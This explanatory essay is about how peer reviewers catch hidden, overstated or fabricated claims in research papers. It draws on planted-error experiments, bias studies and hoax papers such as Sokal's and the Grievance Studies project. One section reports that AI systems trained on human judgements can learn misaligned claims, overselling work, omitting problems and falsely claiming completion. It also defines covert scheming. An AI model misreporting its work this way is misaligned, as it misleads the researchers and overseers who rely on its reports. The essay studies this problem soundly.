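# Detecting Research Papers Whose Framing Hides What They Really Claim

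## How a paper can hide what it claims, and what a reviewer sees

Researchers report most of their work in papers. Before publishing a paper, a journal or conference usually asks other specialists to look for faults in it, a practice called peer review. ICMJE's *Responsibilities in the Submission and Peer-Review Process*, guidance from a committee of medical journal editors, defines peer review as critical assessment by experts who are usually not on the journal's staff. It also acknowledges that people widely debate the value of peer review. Peer review is still the main check on a finding before doctors, officials and other scientists rely on it.

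Reviewers first see a paper through its framing: the title, the abstract, the stated question, the account of its contribution and the choice of emphasis. A hidden claim is a claim, choice or purpose that matters to the paper's conclusion but is obscured by this framing, intentionally or not. A reviewer's chance of finding one depends a good deal on what material they can examine.

### What reviewers receive

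A journal editor reads the submission first and either rejects it or invites reviewers, commonly two or three, to send written reports. The editor makes the decision and, under the ICMJE guidance, does not have to follow the reviewers, whether they recommend acceptance or rejection. Most reviewers are anonymous volunteers. Hamilton, Fraser and colleagues surveyed 322 editors in ecology, economics, medicine, physics and psychology for *Journal policies and editors' opinions on peer review* (2020). Of these editors, 57% used a system that hides the reviewers' names from authors but shows reviewers the authors' names, and another 36% hid the names on both sides.

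Computer science relies more on conferences, which handle thousands of submissions against a single deadline. Under the 2026 handbook of NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, each paper goes to an area chair. This researcher oversees the reviews, weighs them and settles the decision with a more senior chair. In *Refining the Review Cycle* (2026), the organisers told area chairs that their judgement in combining reviews "largely determines our program".

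Reviewers often read only the paper. NeurIPS limits the main text to nine pages. Authors may add appendices and a file of code and data, but under the handbook reviewers need not read this supplementary material. Reviewers also rate their own confidence from 1 to 5. Those who choose 1, 2 or 3 admit that they did not carefully check the mathematics or other details, even though level 3 is labeled "fairly confident".

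ICMJE encourages medical editors to review study protocols and statistical plans, and some journals request an independent statistical analysis of trial data. Schulte, Goldberg and colleagues (2024), in *Peer review of clinical and translational research manuscripts*, note that some journals retain biostatisticians for review but few others do. In the survey by Hamilton and colleagues, 12% of journals required authors to post their data in a trusted repository, while 57% only encouraged sharing. Of the 210 editors who took a clear position, 95% would support a reviewer who asked to see the raw data. But reviewers may seldom ask. In *Open science practices among early-career human-computer interaction researchers in the US*, a small interview study, most of those who had reviewed papers did not request code or data when the conference did not require it.

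Reviewers also have little time. *Scientific sinkhole* (LeBlanc, Barnes and colleagues, 2023) found that they spent a median of four hours on a first review and two on a revised version, and that 87.5% had never received any compensation. The sample was recruited largely through social media and 44% of it lived in Canada, but older surveys collected in *A billion-dollar donation* (Aczel and colleagues, 2021) gave somewhat higher figures of 5, 6 and 8.5 hours. All these times are reviewers' own estimates. *Inside The Unjournal* (Reinstein, 2025) reported a median of eight hours, with a range from 3 to 32, for The Unjournal, an organisation that arranges evaluations of research outside the journal system. In a working day, a reviewer can read a paper closely and write a report, but can rarely repeat the analysis. One engineering researcher in India, answering the survey of 452 professors in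 *Reproducibility and replicability in research*, admitted being unwilling to check code by running it when under time pressure.

AI systems now do some of this reading. An AI reviewer is a system built on a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, that reads a paper and writes a review of it. Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues ran one for the AAAI-26 conference on all 22,977 papers that reached full review, in less than a day and for under a dollar per paper (*AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale*, 2026). Each paper got one clearly labelled AI review, with no score or recommendation, alongside at least two human reviews, and people made the decisions. Informal use is also common. The publisher Frontiers surveyed 1,645 researchers in May and June 2025 and found that 53% of reviewers use AI tools (*Most peer reviewers now use AI, and publishing policy must keep pace*, 2025). An AI overseer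 is an AI system that checks another AI system's work for the people responsible for that work. Those people can give the overseer the work log, a step-by-step record of what the other system did during a project, including runs it did not report. A conference's AI reviewer works from the submitted paper, much as its human reviewers do.

### From method to finding

A reviewer who has only the paper can still test whether its parts are consistent with each other. *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers* (Dycke and Gurevych, 2025) defines this test by dividing an empirical paper into four building blocks. The method is the experimental set-up, which generates the results, such as the numbers in a table. Researchers draw conclusions from the results and sum up those conclusions in a finding, which they offer as their contribution to knowledge.

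Each block has to support the one above it. Write F for the set of findings in a paper, C(f) for the conclusions beneath a finding f, and R(c) for the results beneath a conclusion c. Then:

- a result is sound if and only if the method follows good scientific practice and plausibly produces that result;
- a conclusion c is sound if and only if every result in R(c) is sound and those results jointly support c;
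- a finding f is sound if and only if every conclusion in C(f) is sound and those conclusions jointly support f.

The paper is sound only if every finding in F is sound. C(f) and R(c) contain only what is needed to support a finding, so any failure in that support makes the finding unsound. Dycke and Gurevych wrote this test for experimental papers on AI and language processing. A mathematical proof or an opinion piece would need a different one.

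One of their examples shows how small a break can be. The original finding was that a system called Spoken-LLM outperforms "text-only baselines and prior speech LLM methods", that is, comparison systems that work from text alone and earlier language models for speech. Dycke and Gurevych had a language model rewrite the finding so that Spoken-LLM "outperforms all existing models". The experiments did not change. But the new wording needs a further conclusion, that no model outside those two groups does better, and the comparison with those two groups cannot supply it. The rewritten sentence is an unsupported claim, meaning a claim that goes beyond what the paper's own results show. (They made such edits to test AI reviewers, whose reviews showed no significant response to them.)

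The altered sentence is shorter and more confident than the original, and a hurried reader could easily prefer it. Dycke and Gurevych treat the soundness of a paper's logic as independent of its convincingness, which comes from the moves that make it seem interesting and credible. Their distinction is conceptual. They did not measure how often persuasive papers are sound, and the two may well go together in practice. Still, finding a paper persuasive is not the same as checking the links in its argument.

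A reviewer can do most of that checking with only the paper. Judging the method takes knowledge of the field, but checking whether the results support the conclusions, and whether the conclusions support the finding, mainly takes careful reading. The definition requires only that the method plausibly produce the result, so invented numbers of a believable size would still meet it.

### Four kinds of hidden claim

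A paper's chain of reasoning can hold together even when something underlying it is wrong, so it helps to sort hidden claims by where a reviewer can find signs of them. A hypothetical study of an app that teaches children to read can serve as an example.

A reviewer can catch an overstated claim from the paper alone. Suppose the team tested the app for six weeks on 60 nine-year-olds at one school, described this plainly in the methods section, and chose the title "A reading app that raises literacy in primary schools". The title claims more than the study tested, which is the same fault as in the Spoken-LLM example. A reviewer with four hours and the submitted file can see this by comparing the title with the methods.

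A reviewer can find traces of undisclosed choices outside the paper. Suppose a paper with a modest title reports one reading test on which the children with the app did better, but the team gave eight tests and left out the seven that showed no significant difference. The paper's reasoning seems sound at every step. Yet if the app had no effect, and the eight tests were independent with the usual 5% threshold for significance, the chance of at least one false success would be 1 − 0.95⁸, or about 34%. A reader who knows of only one test cannot make that calculation. The study plan might list all eight, if the team wrote one before it had results. So might the team's notebooks, its code or, where an AI system did the research, the system's work log.

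Comparing a paper with its plan can fail to reveal false data. For example, the team might report all eight tests even though an assistant who had fallen behind made up the scores of 20 children. The raw data for each child may show signs of this, such as a run of identical scores or a result for a pupil who had already left the school. Clumsy invention sometimes also leaves impossible figures in the published tables, but reviewers can't count on that.

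A hidden thesis or purpose may not appear in any document. Suppose the tests, the scores and the title are all in order, but the team ran the study to help the app's maker persuade a ministry to employ fewer reading teachers. For that reason, they compared the app with no extra lessons instead of with lessons from a teacher. The stated question is whether the app helps, but the study serves the thesis that the app can replace teachers, which the team neither stated nor tested. A contract or an email might reveal this, or nobody may have written it down. A NeurIPS reviewer would not normally learn even who paid for the work, since authors submit anonymously and declare funding and competing interests in the final version, after acceptance.

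One paper can contain several of these. Their order shows where a reviewer's extra effort will help, not how serious they are. Reading the paper twice as carefully will help a reviewer catch more overstated claims, but will hardly help them detect the 20 made-up scores.

### Intent, error and emphasis

An author can hide a claim without meaning to. Medical researchers use the word "spin" for reporting that makes results look better or stronger than they are, which is common in reports of clinical trials. Boutron and Ravaud (2018), in *Misrepresentation and distortion of research in biomedical literature*, judge it almost impossible to tell whether a given case comes from a poor grasp of method, imitation of common practice, unconscious habit or intent to mislead. They add that spin often favours the author's financial or academic interests. If reviewers had to prove bad faith, they would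 almost never reach a verdict. They can check how far a claim goes beyond its evidence without knowing the author's intent, and readers who trust the claim are misled in the same way whether or not the author meant to mislead them.

A misaligned claim is one shaped by an aim its readers did not set, such as winning approval or a score, rather than by the question asked. People make such claims under pressure to publish. In *Reproducibility and replicability in research*, 58% of the American respondents and 46% of the Indian ones named that pressure as a cause of results that others cannot reproduce. AI systems can learn to make misaligned claims in training, as Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the AI Security Institute, a British government body, explain in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026). When developers train a system on human judgements of its research, the training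 discourages the errors that the judges notice, so the remaining errors are concentrated among the ones that reviewers are least likely to catch. This can happen even if the system is not scheming, by which they mean covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective.

Their argument is about where automated research could lead, and little measurement supports it so far. Milder symptoms are already familiar. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (April 2026) describes AI systems that oversell their work, fail to mention problems and claim to have finished when they clearly have not, mostly on tasks that are large or hard to check with a program.

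Whether a claim is misaligned is separate from whether the results support it. A student who is trying hard to answer the question may misread a statistical test and claim much more than the results show. A system that has learned to please its graders will sometimes do so with a claim that its results fully support.

An arithmetic slip in a table is not a hidden claim if the table also gives the figures that went into the sum, because any reader can redo it. But an honest mistake can still hide something. If someone on the reading-app team accidentally swaps the labels of the two groups in the data file and nobody notices, the paper rests on false data that its readers cannot see.

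Every author also has to choose what to put first. Boutron and Ravaud accept that choices about which analyses to report, and how, can be legitimate in one context and misleading in another. They point to the difference between relative and absolute risk. If a drug cuts the rate of a disease from 2 in 10,000 people to 1 in 10,000, it halves the relative risk and lowers the absolute risk by 0.01 percentage points. "Halves the risk" is fair emphasis if the abstract also gives the starting rate, but it hides how small the absolute benefit is if the abstract omits that rate and recommends the drug for everyone.

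Poor writing can look just like concealment, and usually the quickest way to tell them apart is to ask the authors. Schulte and colleagues advise reviewers to treat a vague description of a study's design or aims as fixable and to request clarification. A design that does not fit the aim generally cannot be fixed without a new study. Reviewers can use the authors' answer to sort hidden claims in much the same way. If the authors can supply the missing detail and their conclusion stands, the problem was poor writing. If they have to claim less once they add the detail, the vague wording hid an unsupported claim, whether or not they knew it.

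## Know how many errors human reviewers find

A reviewer can ask the authors about a weak point only after noticing it. To learn how often reviewers notice, researchers send them papers with planted errors and measure the detection rate, which is the share of those errors that a reviewer finds. Dycke and Gurevych used this method to test AI reviewers, but the best-known experiments on people took place at medical journals between the 1990s and 2009, before reviewers had AI tools.

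### Two or three errors out of nine

The largest of these experiments involved about 600 reviewers for the *BMJ*, a general medical journal. In *Effects of training on quality of peer review*, Schroter, Black and colleagues (2004) tested whether training helps. They took three published papers, each describing a randomised trial (an experiment that assigns people to groups by chance) that compared ways of organising clinical work. They removed the authors' names, changed the titles and added nine major and five minor errors of method to each paper. Reviewers received the papers one at a time, four to six months apart, with the journal's usual guidance and three weeks to reply.

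Reviewers missed most of the errors. Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008) reexamined the same reviews in *What errors do peer reviewers detect* and found that reviewers caught an average of 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, or 29% to 33%. Reviewers did worse on the minor errors, finding an average of 0.85 to 1.09 out of five, according to Houghton (2022) in *Keep calm and carry on*, a commentary on academic publishing. Individual reviewers also varied widely, with a standard deviation of about 1.9 for major errors, so it was not unusual for a reviewer to find only one major error or as many as four.

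Biased randomisation was the error reviewers caught most often in all three papers. If the people running a trial can influence who goes into which group, the groups may differ from the start, and later analysis can rarely correct for that. More than 60% of the reviewers who recommended rejection identified this error, compared with fewer than 40% of the other reviewers. Schroter and colleagues warned editors in particular about errors concerning a study's context. A paper's account of its context is part of its framing, so reviewers may also miss claims hidden there.

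Reviewers often reached the right verdict after finding only a few errors. Schroter and colleagues considered the test papers so poor that reviewers should have rejected them. On the first paper, 70% of the reviewers who went on to complete another review recommended rejection, as did 58% of those who dropped out. That may be enough for an editor who only needs to decide whether to reject a paper. But authors revise in response to the errors that reviewers list, so after a rejection they can fix three errors, leave six and submit the paper to another journal.

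All three test papers were bad, so the trial could not measure the false alarm rate, the share of sound papers that a reviewer wrongly flags. A reviewer who rejected all three unread would have been right each time.

An earlier experiment at the same journal gave similar numbers. *Peer review* (Smith, 1997), an editorial by the *BMJ*'s editor at the time, describes how Fiona Godlee and two colleagues inserted eight errors into a paper the journal was about to publish and sent it to 420 potential reviewers. The 221 who replied spotted a median of two errors. Nobody spotted more than five, and 16% spotted none. Godlee's team mainly wanted to know whether hiding the authors' names from reviewers or making reviewers sign their reports would help. Neither significantly changed the number of errors found, and group averages ranged only from 1.7 to 2.1.

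Baxt, Waeckerle and colleagues (1998), in *Who reviews the reviewers?*, wrote a paper about an invented trial of a migraine drug and put ten major and 13 minor errors in it. Just over 200 reviewers for *Annals of Emergency Medicine* reviewed it. Those who recommended rejection found 39% of the major errors, those who asked for revisions found 30%, and the 15 who would have accepted the paper found 17%. Baxt and colleagues also reported that 68% of the reviewers did not realise that the paper's results failed to support its conclusions.

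All these figures describe one reviewer working alone, but most papers get two or three. If three reviewers each had an independent 30% chance of finding any given error, together they would find 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%, of the errors. The real figure is probably lower, because reviewers tend to catch the same things. If each reviewer instead had a 60% chance of finding any error in one half of the set, and none could find those in the other half, one reviewer would still find 30% on average, but three together would find only 47%. An editor can raise the total more by choosing reviewers who look for different things than by adding more of the same kind.

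### Whether a welcome result lowers scrutiny

In those experiments, every reviewer of a paper saw the same results. Emerson, Warme and colleagues (2010) varied the result to see whether it affects how hard reviewers look for errors. They fabricated a trial report in two versions that differed only in the main finding. In one version the treatment worked, and in the other the groups did not differ. 210 reviewers for two orthopaedic journals each assessed one version, according to *Positive-outcome bias in peer review*, a summary from EASE, an association of science editors.

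Reviewers of the no-difference version found an average of 0.85 planted errors, while reviewers of the positive version found 0.41, about half as many. The methods section was identical in both versions, but reviewers of the positive version scored it higher (8.24 against 7.53). They also recommended publication more often (97.3% against 80.0%).

The gap in recommendations may be defensible, because editors and readers may have good reasons to want a paper about a treatment that works. The other two gaps are harder to excuse. A reviewer might fairly worry more about a small sample when a trial finds no difference, because a larger trial might have found one. But most flaws in a method are equally serious whatever the result, so a reviewer who likes the result still has to look for them.

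Wording alone may matter less. In *The Influence of Promotional Language on Evaluations of Biomedical Literature*, Millar and Budgell took four abstracts from spinal-care journals and made a second version of each by adding six promotional phrases, such as "carefully designed" and "convincing evidence". Chiropractic students rated abstracts on a ten-point scale for rigour, novelty, the researchers' competence and how likely the students themselves were to apply the findings. By January 2025, 36 students at three institutions had taken part. Their ratings of the promotional and plain versions did not differ significantly, with an estimated effect of 0.067 points.

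This does not contradict the result of Emerson and colleagues, because the two trials changed different things. Millar and Budgell added phrases without changing the findings, and a reader can discount "carefully designed" as the kind of thing authors write. A positive result is harder to discount because it looks like evidence that the method worked. The tasks also differed, since the students gave an overall impression of a short abstract, while the orthopaedic reviewers could find or miss specific errors in a whole paper. A student might read one version less critically and still rate the rigour of both at 7, so the ratings would not show the difference.

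The sample is also small, which Millar and Budgell list as a limitation, and they were still recruiting when they reported these results. They also cite an earlier study in which grant proposals with more promotional language were more likely to win funding, though the language may not have been the reason. Nobody seems to have shown yet that promotional wording misleads reviewers, and 36 students are too few to rule it out. Emerson and colleagues had 210 specialists reviewing for journals in their own field, so their result is a better guide to how reviewers behave.

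Neither trial tested spin, which can make a null result read like a positive one. If reviewers relax when they see a positive result, they may also relax when a paper only appears to have one. An easy precaution is to read the methods section first and write down its faults before looking at the results. Emerson and colleagues did not test this, but it follows from their findings, since a reviewer who does not yet know the result cannot judge the methods more leniently because of it.

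### Attempts to improve reviewers

Schroter and colleagues found that training helps a little, for a while. After reviewing the first paper, one group of *BMJ* reviewers attended a full-day workshop on what editors want and how to appraise a randomised trial, a second group studied similar material at home, and a control group received no training. On the second paper, the home-study group found an average of 3.14 of the nine major errors, the workshop group 2.96 and the control group 2.13. On the third paper, about six months after the training, the trained groups were still slightly ahead, at 3.37 and 3.18 against 2.71, but the difference was no longer statistically significant after adjusting for how well the reviewers had done at the start.

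About four in five of the trained reviewers expected their reviews to improve. After training, 92% of the home-study group and 84% of the workshop group recommended rejecting the second paper, compared with 76% of the control group. The test included no sound paper, so we can't tell how much of the difference came from reviewers becoming more perceptive and how much from their becoming harsher.

Two later reviews of the evidence on training reached slightly different conclusions. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* (Bruce, Chauvin and colleagues, 2016) combined the results of randomised trials at biomedical journals and found that training did not improve the quality of reviewers' reports. Four of the five training trials came from one journal, *Annals of Emergency Medicine*, and were small, with between 22 and 95 reviewers in each analysis. A more recent review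 of ten studies by Cochrane, an organisation that assesses medical evidence, concluded that training may slightly improve reviewers' ability to detect errors. Both conclusions can be right, because Bruce and colleagues looked at ratings of the whole report, including its tone and constructiveness, and a reviewer can find one more error without writing a noticeably better report.

Choosing reviewers by their credentials may not help much either. *The Relationship of Previous Training and Experience of Journal Peer Reviewers* (Callaham and Tercier, 2007) compared the backgrounds of 306 experienced reviewers with editors' ratings of 2,856 of their reviews over four years. Most of the background characteristics, including academic rank and formal training in statistics or critical appraisal, did not predict better reviews. But Schroter and colleagues cite earlier research in which reviewers with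 extended training in epidemiology and statistics did write better reviews. Both findings are correlations based on ratings of reviews, not counts of errors found.

Reminding reviewers what to check has also had disappointing results. *Reminding Peer Reviewers of Reporting Guideline Items to Improve Completeness* (Speich, Mann and colleagues, 2023) describes two randomised trials with working journals, among them the *BMJ* and *PLOS Medicine*. For half of the manuscripts, the editorial office emailed the reviewers a list of ten important items that authors often report badly, with a short explanation of each, and asked them to request anything missing. The items came from standard checklists, one for reports of randomised trials and one for trial protocols, the plans researchers write beforehand. Nobody told the reviewers or authors about the experiment.

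The emails made no clear difference. Among 243 published trial reports, the average paper reported 69.3% of the ten items adequately if its reviewers had received the email and 66.6% if they had not. Among 178 published protocols, the figures were 46.1% and 45.6%. Given the uncertainty in these figures, the benefit could be as large as 8 percentage points in the first trial and 6 in the second, so the emails could have had a small effect but not a large one. Speich and colleagues measured only what appeared in the published article, so some reviewers may have asked for a missing item and been ignored by the authors or the editor. Either way, a published protocol typically lacked an adequate account of about half of the ten items, even after a reviewer had received a list of them.

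Adding a statistical reviewer to the usual ones worked better. Bruce and colleagues found that it raised papers' scores by 0.58 standard deviations compared with the usual reviewers alone (95% confidence interval 0.19 to 0.98), a moderate effect by the usual conventions. The estimate comes from two trials at one Spanish journal, *Medicina Clínica*, with 105 manuscripts in total. Both trials used a scale that measures whether authors describe their work clearly enough for readers to judge it, not whether the work is good. A statistical reviewer can therefore make a paper easier to check, but these trials do not establish that one will find more of its errors.

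Adding a statistician may achieve more than emailing a reminder because the statistician brings extra hours and skills that the other reviewers may lack, while a reminder asks reviewers to fit more checks into the same few hours. Journals can also make reviewers more accountable, but the results are mixed. When reviewers knew that authors, other reviewers or the public would learn their names, the quality of their reports rose slightly, by 0.14 standard deviations, but the odds that they recommended rejection fell by 44%. Editors who worry about accepting weak papers might not want that tradeoff.

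### What planted errors cannot measure

A reviewer may notice an error and not mention it. Trisha Greenhalgh, a professor of primary care at Oxford, was one of the reviewers in Godlee's experiment and did not know that the paper was a test. In a pair of letters by Greenhalgh and Wells to *Times Higher Education*, she recalls telling the *BMJ* that the paper had a number of fatal flaws, listing three of them and offering fuller comments, which the editors never requested. She suspects that many other reviewers also wrote just enough to get the paper rejected, then went back to their own work. If she is right, the experiment undercounted the errors that reviewers noticed.

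Schroter and colleagues accept that some of their reviewers may have stopped once they had found enough errors to condemn a paper. But this cannot explain most of the shortfall. Reviewers who recommended rejection found more errors than the rest, both at the *BMJ* and in the experiment by Baxt and colleagues, whereas they should have listed fewer if stopping early were the main cause. In the orthopaedic experiment, most reviewers wanted to publish the paper, so they had not stopped because they had found enough to reject it, yet reviewers still found less than one error on average.

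Greenhalgh's point is a reason to be cautious with percentages. Reviewers in Godlee's experiment named about two of eight errors, and those in Schroter's about three of nine. If reviewers tend to write up two or three serious problems however many there are, planting 20 errors would produce a much lower detection rate even with equally careful reviewers. A rate from one experiment is therefore a poor guide to how often reviewers would catch a single serious flaw, which may be easier to overlook in an otherwise good paper or may stand out more.

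Schroter and colleagues also told their reviewers that the papers were part of a study, which could have made them careless or unusually careful. A few searched for the topic and found the original articles. Some then concluded that the papers must be good, while others realised that someone had tampered with them and looked harder. Only 48% of the reviewers approached were eligible and agreed to take part. Those who left after the first paper had found fewer major errors on average than those who stayed (2.11 against 2.67), so the figures for the later papers come from a somewhat better group than the one that started.

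Planted errors may also differ from natural ones. Experimenters choose flaws that are easy to insert and score, and they insert many more than reviewers usually meet. Schroter and colleagues acknowledge that the *BMJ* would not normally send out papers this poor. Natural errors might be harder to find, because the authors did not notice them either. One test used a clinical trial report that already contained discrepancies, places where two statements or figures could not both be true. According to the NHS's *Effect of revealing authors conflicts of interests in peer review*, 260 readers missed 95% of the report's 39 discrepancies, finding about two each. These readers were not appointed reviewers, and one unusually faulty report cannot settle the question, but the result gives no reason to think that people do better with natural errors.

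In all these experiments, a careful enough reader could have found the planted errors from the manuscript alone, so the detection rates do not apply to undisclosed choices or false data.

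## Learn from hoax papers without overreading them

Researchers can plant an error in a paper and count how many people find it, but they can seldom study a hidden purpose, because authors rarely admit to one. Hoaxers are an exception, because they argue for a thesis they reject, get a journal to accept the paper and then announce what they really think, usually that the journal or its whole field has low standards. Readers can then compare the paper's framing with its real purpose. Hoaxes probably succeed less often than the known cases suggest, since hoaxers have little reason to publicise a paper that every journal rejected.

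### Three hoaxes

In 1996 Alan Sokal, a physicist at New York University, sent the cultural studies journal *Social Text* an article he considered nonsense. The article argued that modern physics had undermined the idea of a reality independent of human beings and could serve a liberating politics. The journal did not use peer review at the time. The sociologist Mikko Lagerspetz (2020) adds that the editors asked for changes, which Sokal refused to make, and that they wanted a respected physicist for a special issue on dialogue between disciplines.

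Soon after the parody was published, Sokal exposed the hoax in the magazine *Lingua Franca* and argued that parts of the academic left were getting intellectually lazy. A year later he was more cautious. He wrote, in a passage quoted in Musa al-Gharbi's essay on academic hoaxes, that "not much can be deduced" from the parody's publication. He said it proved only that the editors of one rather marginal journal had published an article on quantum physics that they could not understand, without consulting anyone who could.

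In 2013, John Bohannon, a journalist writing for *Science*, sent a fake paper to 304 open-access journals, which were free to read and charged authors a fee. The paper claimed that a molecule slowed the growth of cancer cells. It contained obvious errors, and he invented its authors and their institutions, according to sciencehabit's Slashdot post *Science Magazine "Sting Operation" Catches Predatory Journals In the Act*. Retraction Watch's *Science reporter spoofs hundreds of open access journals with fake papers* (2013) reports that 157 journals accepted the paper, 98 rejected it, 20 were still considering it and 29 seemed to be defunct. So 62% of the journals that reached a decision accepted it. Only 36 journals sent comments that identified the flaws, and 16 of those accepted the paper anyway, according to infoDOCKET's *Scholarly Publishing* (2013). *PLOS ONE* rejected it and was the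 only journal to raise possible ethical problems. Bohannon revealed the test in *Science*.

The Grievance Studies project took more work. In 2017 and 2018 Helen Pluckrose, James Lindsay and Peter Boghossian wrote 20 papers for journals in fields they called "grievance studies", including gender studies and race studies. *Academic Grievance Studies and the Corruption of Scholarship* (Areo, 2018) explains their method. For each paper they chose a conclusion they found absurd or unethical, then bent the existing literature to support it. They used false or borrowed names, refused to pay for publication and decided to confess if an editor or reviewer asked whether a paper was a hoax. Their crude early papers failed, and they conceded they had been wrong to expect leading gender-studies journals to publish obvious hoaxes. They then followed reviewers' advice and imitated the field more closely.

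When the hoaxers stopped, journals had accepted seven of their papers, seven had no final outcome yet, and they had given up on six. Lagerspetz went through the correspondence the hoaxers released and counted 21 final decisions, 14 of them rejections. Six of the seven acceptances followed peer review. *Hypatia*, a journal of feminist philosophy, accepted a paper arguing that hoaxes against social justice scholarship are unethical and come from ignorance and a desire to preserve privilege, although the hoaxers believed the opposite.

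Reviewers did object to the papers, sometimes on good grounds. One reviewer of a paper about four men who watched pornography for a year said to remove the statistics because it made no sense to analyse numbers from four people. Another reviewer questioned the rigour of the data in a paper about men at Hooters restaurants, and *Gender & Society* rejected a study of transgender people at work after mostly critical reviews. The best-known paper claimed to find a "rape culture" among dogs in the parks of Portland, Oregon. Its reviewers asked about the methods, and the next version described the invented fieldwork in more detail. The reviewers of a paper on feminism and AI made only superficial requests, asking for a shorter text in the journal's style.

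The dog park paper also ended the project. Al-Gharbi describes how a writer at *Reason* magazine found it so absurd that he hoped it was a hoax. A reporter for *Campus Reform* then looked for the author, "Helen Wilson", and found no colleagues at her institute and no university that could confirm her doctorate. The journal asked for proof of identity, a *Wall Street Journal* reporter began investigating, and in August 2018 the three confessed to the newspaper. The thesis made these readers suspicious, but they found their evidence by checking whether the author existed, which a reviewer cannot do if the journal hides authors' names.

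### What an acceptance can show

Of these hoaxes, only the Grievance Studies project clearly tested whether reviewers can detect a disguised paper, which is why a contributor to Quillette's *The Grievance Studies Scandal* (2018) wrote that this time there were "no excuses". *Social Text* had no reviewers, and 16 of Bohannon's journals accepted his paper after somebody had pointed out its flaws.

Even that project is hard to interpret without a comparison. *Why the "Hoax" Paper of Baldwin (2018) Should Be Reinstated*, by the cognitive scientist Geoff Cole (2020), points out that the project had no control condition, such as similar papers sent to journals in other fields. If psychology journals also accepted a third of carefully revised fakes, the result would reflect on peer review in general, not on gender studies in particular. According to al-Gharbi, similar studies go back at least to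 1975, and most included a control group and kept accepted fakes out of print.

The hoaxers replied that rigorous scholarship takes several months. That explains why they had no controls, but the comparison is still missing. They can still make the narrower claim that these journals accepted papers they should have rejected, provided the papers were bad.

The choice of journals also affected the results. Of Bohannon's 304 targets, 137 (45%) appeared on a list of possible "predatory" publishers, which print almost anything for a fee. Journals from the three biggest open-access publishers rejected his paper, according to the University of Iowa Libraries. In *Passing the test* (2013), an editorial from another journal that rejected it, Hackett, Moulton and Raff note that he tested only open-access journals, so he could not show that open access was the problem. *Stress testing journals* (2020)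 also tested subscription journals, using an already published paper. Of the 308 journals that replied, only four accepted it, all of them presumed predatory. The two studies' acceptance rates are not comparable, because 133 of the 291 rejections in the second cited ethical problems such as plagiarism, but the result is another sign that a journal's type matters a great deal.

Pluckrose, Lindsay and Boghossian aimed for the highest-ranked journals they could. But Lagerspetz found that the journals that accepted their papers had a lower mean impact factor (a measure of how often researchers cite a journal's articles) than those that rejected them, 0.891 compared with 1.583.

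The invented data caused the most dispute. *The Grievance Studies Affair; One Funeral at a Time* (Cole, 2021) reports that five of the 20 papers contained invented data and that journals accepted three of them. Journals also accepted four of the other 15. These numbers are small, and several papers never got a final decision, but Lagerspetz also concludes that inventing data was the most reliable way to get a paper accepted. He notes that reviewers have almost no way to recognise invented data.

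The hoaxers answered that their data were "preposterous" as well as false, and compared themselves to security testers who try to get fake passports past border control. Their dog park paper claimed that its author had examined the genitals of nearly 10,000 dogs in 1,000 hours. Cole replies that this is only ten dogs an hour, and that researchers in a genuine 2015 study also spent a year watching dogs mate. He adds that border agents are always looking for fake passports, while reviewers assume that data are honest. Reviewers also usually see only the author's description of the data, while an agent can inspect the passport itself.

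Boghossian's employer, Portland State University, ruled that he should have obtained ethical approval for the project. Areo's *Academic Freedom or Social Justice* (2019) objected that an audit isn't valid if the people being audited are warned first. Yet the *BMJ* researchers told their reviewers they were part of a study, and the reviewers still missed most of the planted errors.

The hoaxers' own framing needs checking too. *A Re-Evaluation of the Grievance Studies Affair* (Cole, 2023) compares the hoax papers with what the hoaxers later said about them. The hoaxers said the dog park paper proposed training men like dogs, but the paper calls this training "purely metaphorical". They said another paper proposed chaining white students to the classroom floor, but it suggested inviting students to sit on the floor or wear light chains. They also said they had rewritten part of Hitler's *Mein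 Kampf* by switching in fashionable buzzwords, but two plagiarism checkers found almost no overlap. Cole suspects faulty memory rather than deceit.

Anyone could have caught these unsupported claims by reading the papers. Cole read hundreds of articles about the affair and credits only three doctoral students, writing in a blog post, with noticing the general mismatch. If the accepted papers were milder than their authors said, the acceptances are less shocking.

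### Whether the author's beliefs matter

Cole also objects, more radically, that an author's private beliefs have no bearing on the merit of the ideas in a paper. He argues that voters should likewise judge a politician by results, even if the politician only wanted money and fame. He cites the neuroscientist V. S. Ramachandran, who published a spoof in 1997 claiming that men prefer blondes because parasites are easier to detect on them. Other scientists then questioned whether it was really a spoof, and Ramachandran himself wrote that the idea was at least as viable as many other theories.

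By the same reasoning, Cole wants the journal *Fat Studies* to reinstate a hoax paper that proposed a non-competitive form of bodybuilding for fat people. He reports that when he and a colleague presented its basic idea to 400 adults, only 9.8% called it ludicrous. In *Understanding the "Grievance Studies Affair" Papers and Why They Should Be Reinstated*, the hoaxers Pluckrose, Lindsay and Boghossian (2021) accept that the journal should reinstate the paper and that people should not think of the project as hoaxes. But they defend their methods, saying they were imitating what the field already publishes.

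Cole is right about claims that rest on an argument the reader can follow. The *Hypatia* paper is only as good as its reasoning, whatever its authors thought of it. But the dog park paper also asked readers to believe that someone had spent 1,000 hours in parks. Nobody had, so its findings are worthless, and Cole condemns the fabrication. Authors therefore need to be honest about what they did, even when their opinion of the conclusion is irrelevant.

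### Charity and trust

The philosopher Neil Levy, in *Philosophy, Bullshit, and Peer Review* (2023), thinks that an author's attitude matters somewhat even for pure arguments. Outside logic, most philosophical arguments only make their conclusions more or less plausible, and readers have to decide how much effort each one deserves. An author who submits a paper vouches that it is worth readers' time, and a hoaxer does this falsely. An author can vouch for a paper honestly without believing its conclusion. William Lycan, for example, defended the view that mind and body are separate substances while admitting that he was unconvinced by it, so readers could take his doubts into account.

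Levy uses "intellectual charity" to mean what readers bring to a text, including time, effort and attention. A charitable reviewer who meets an apparent contradiction tries to resolve it before concluding that the author is confused. This gives difficult and unfamiliar work a fair hearing, and Levy thinks small differences in charity often decide whether a journal rejects a paper or invites a revision. Researchers also need to trust one another. A chemist may be unable to check a physicist's part of a joint project, and researchers who repeated every result they relied on would have little time for anything else.

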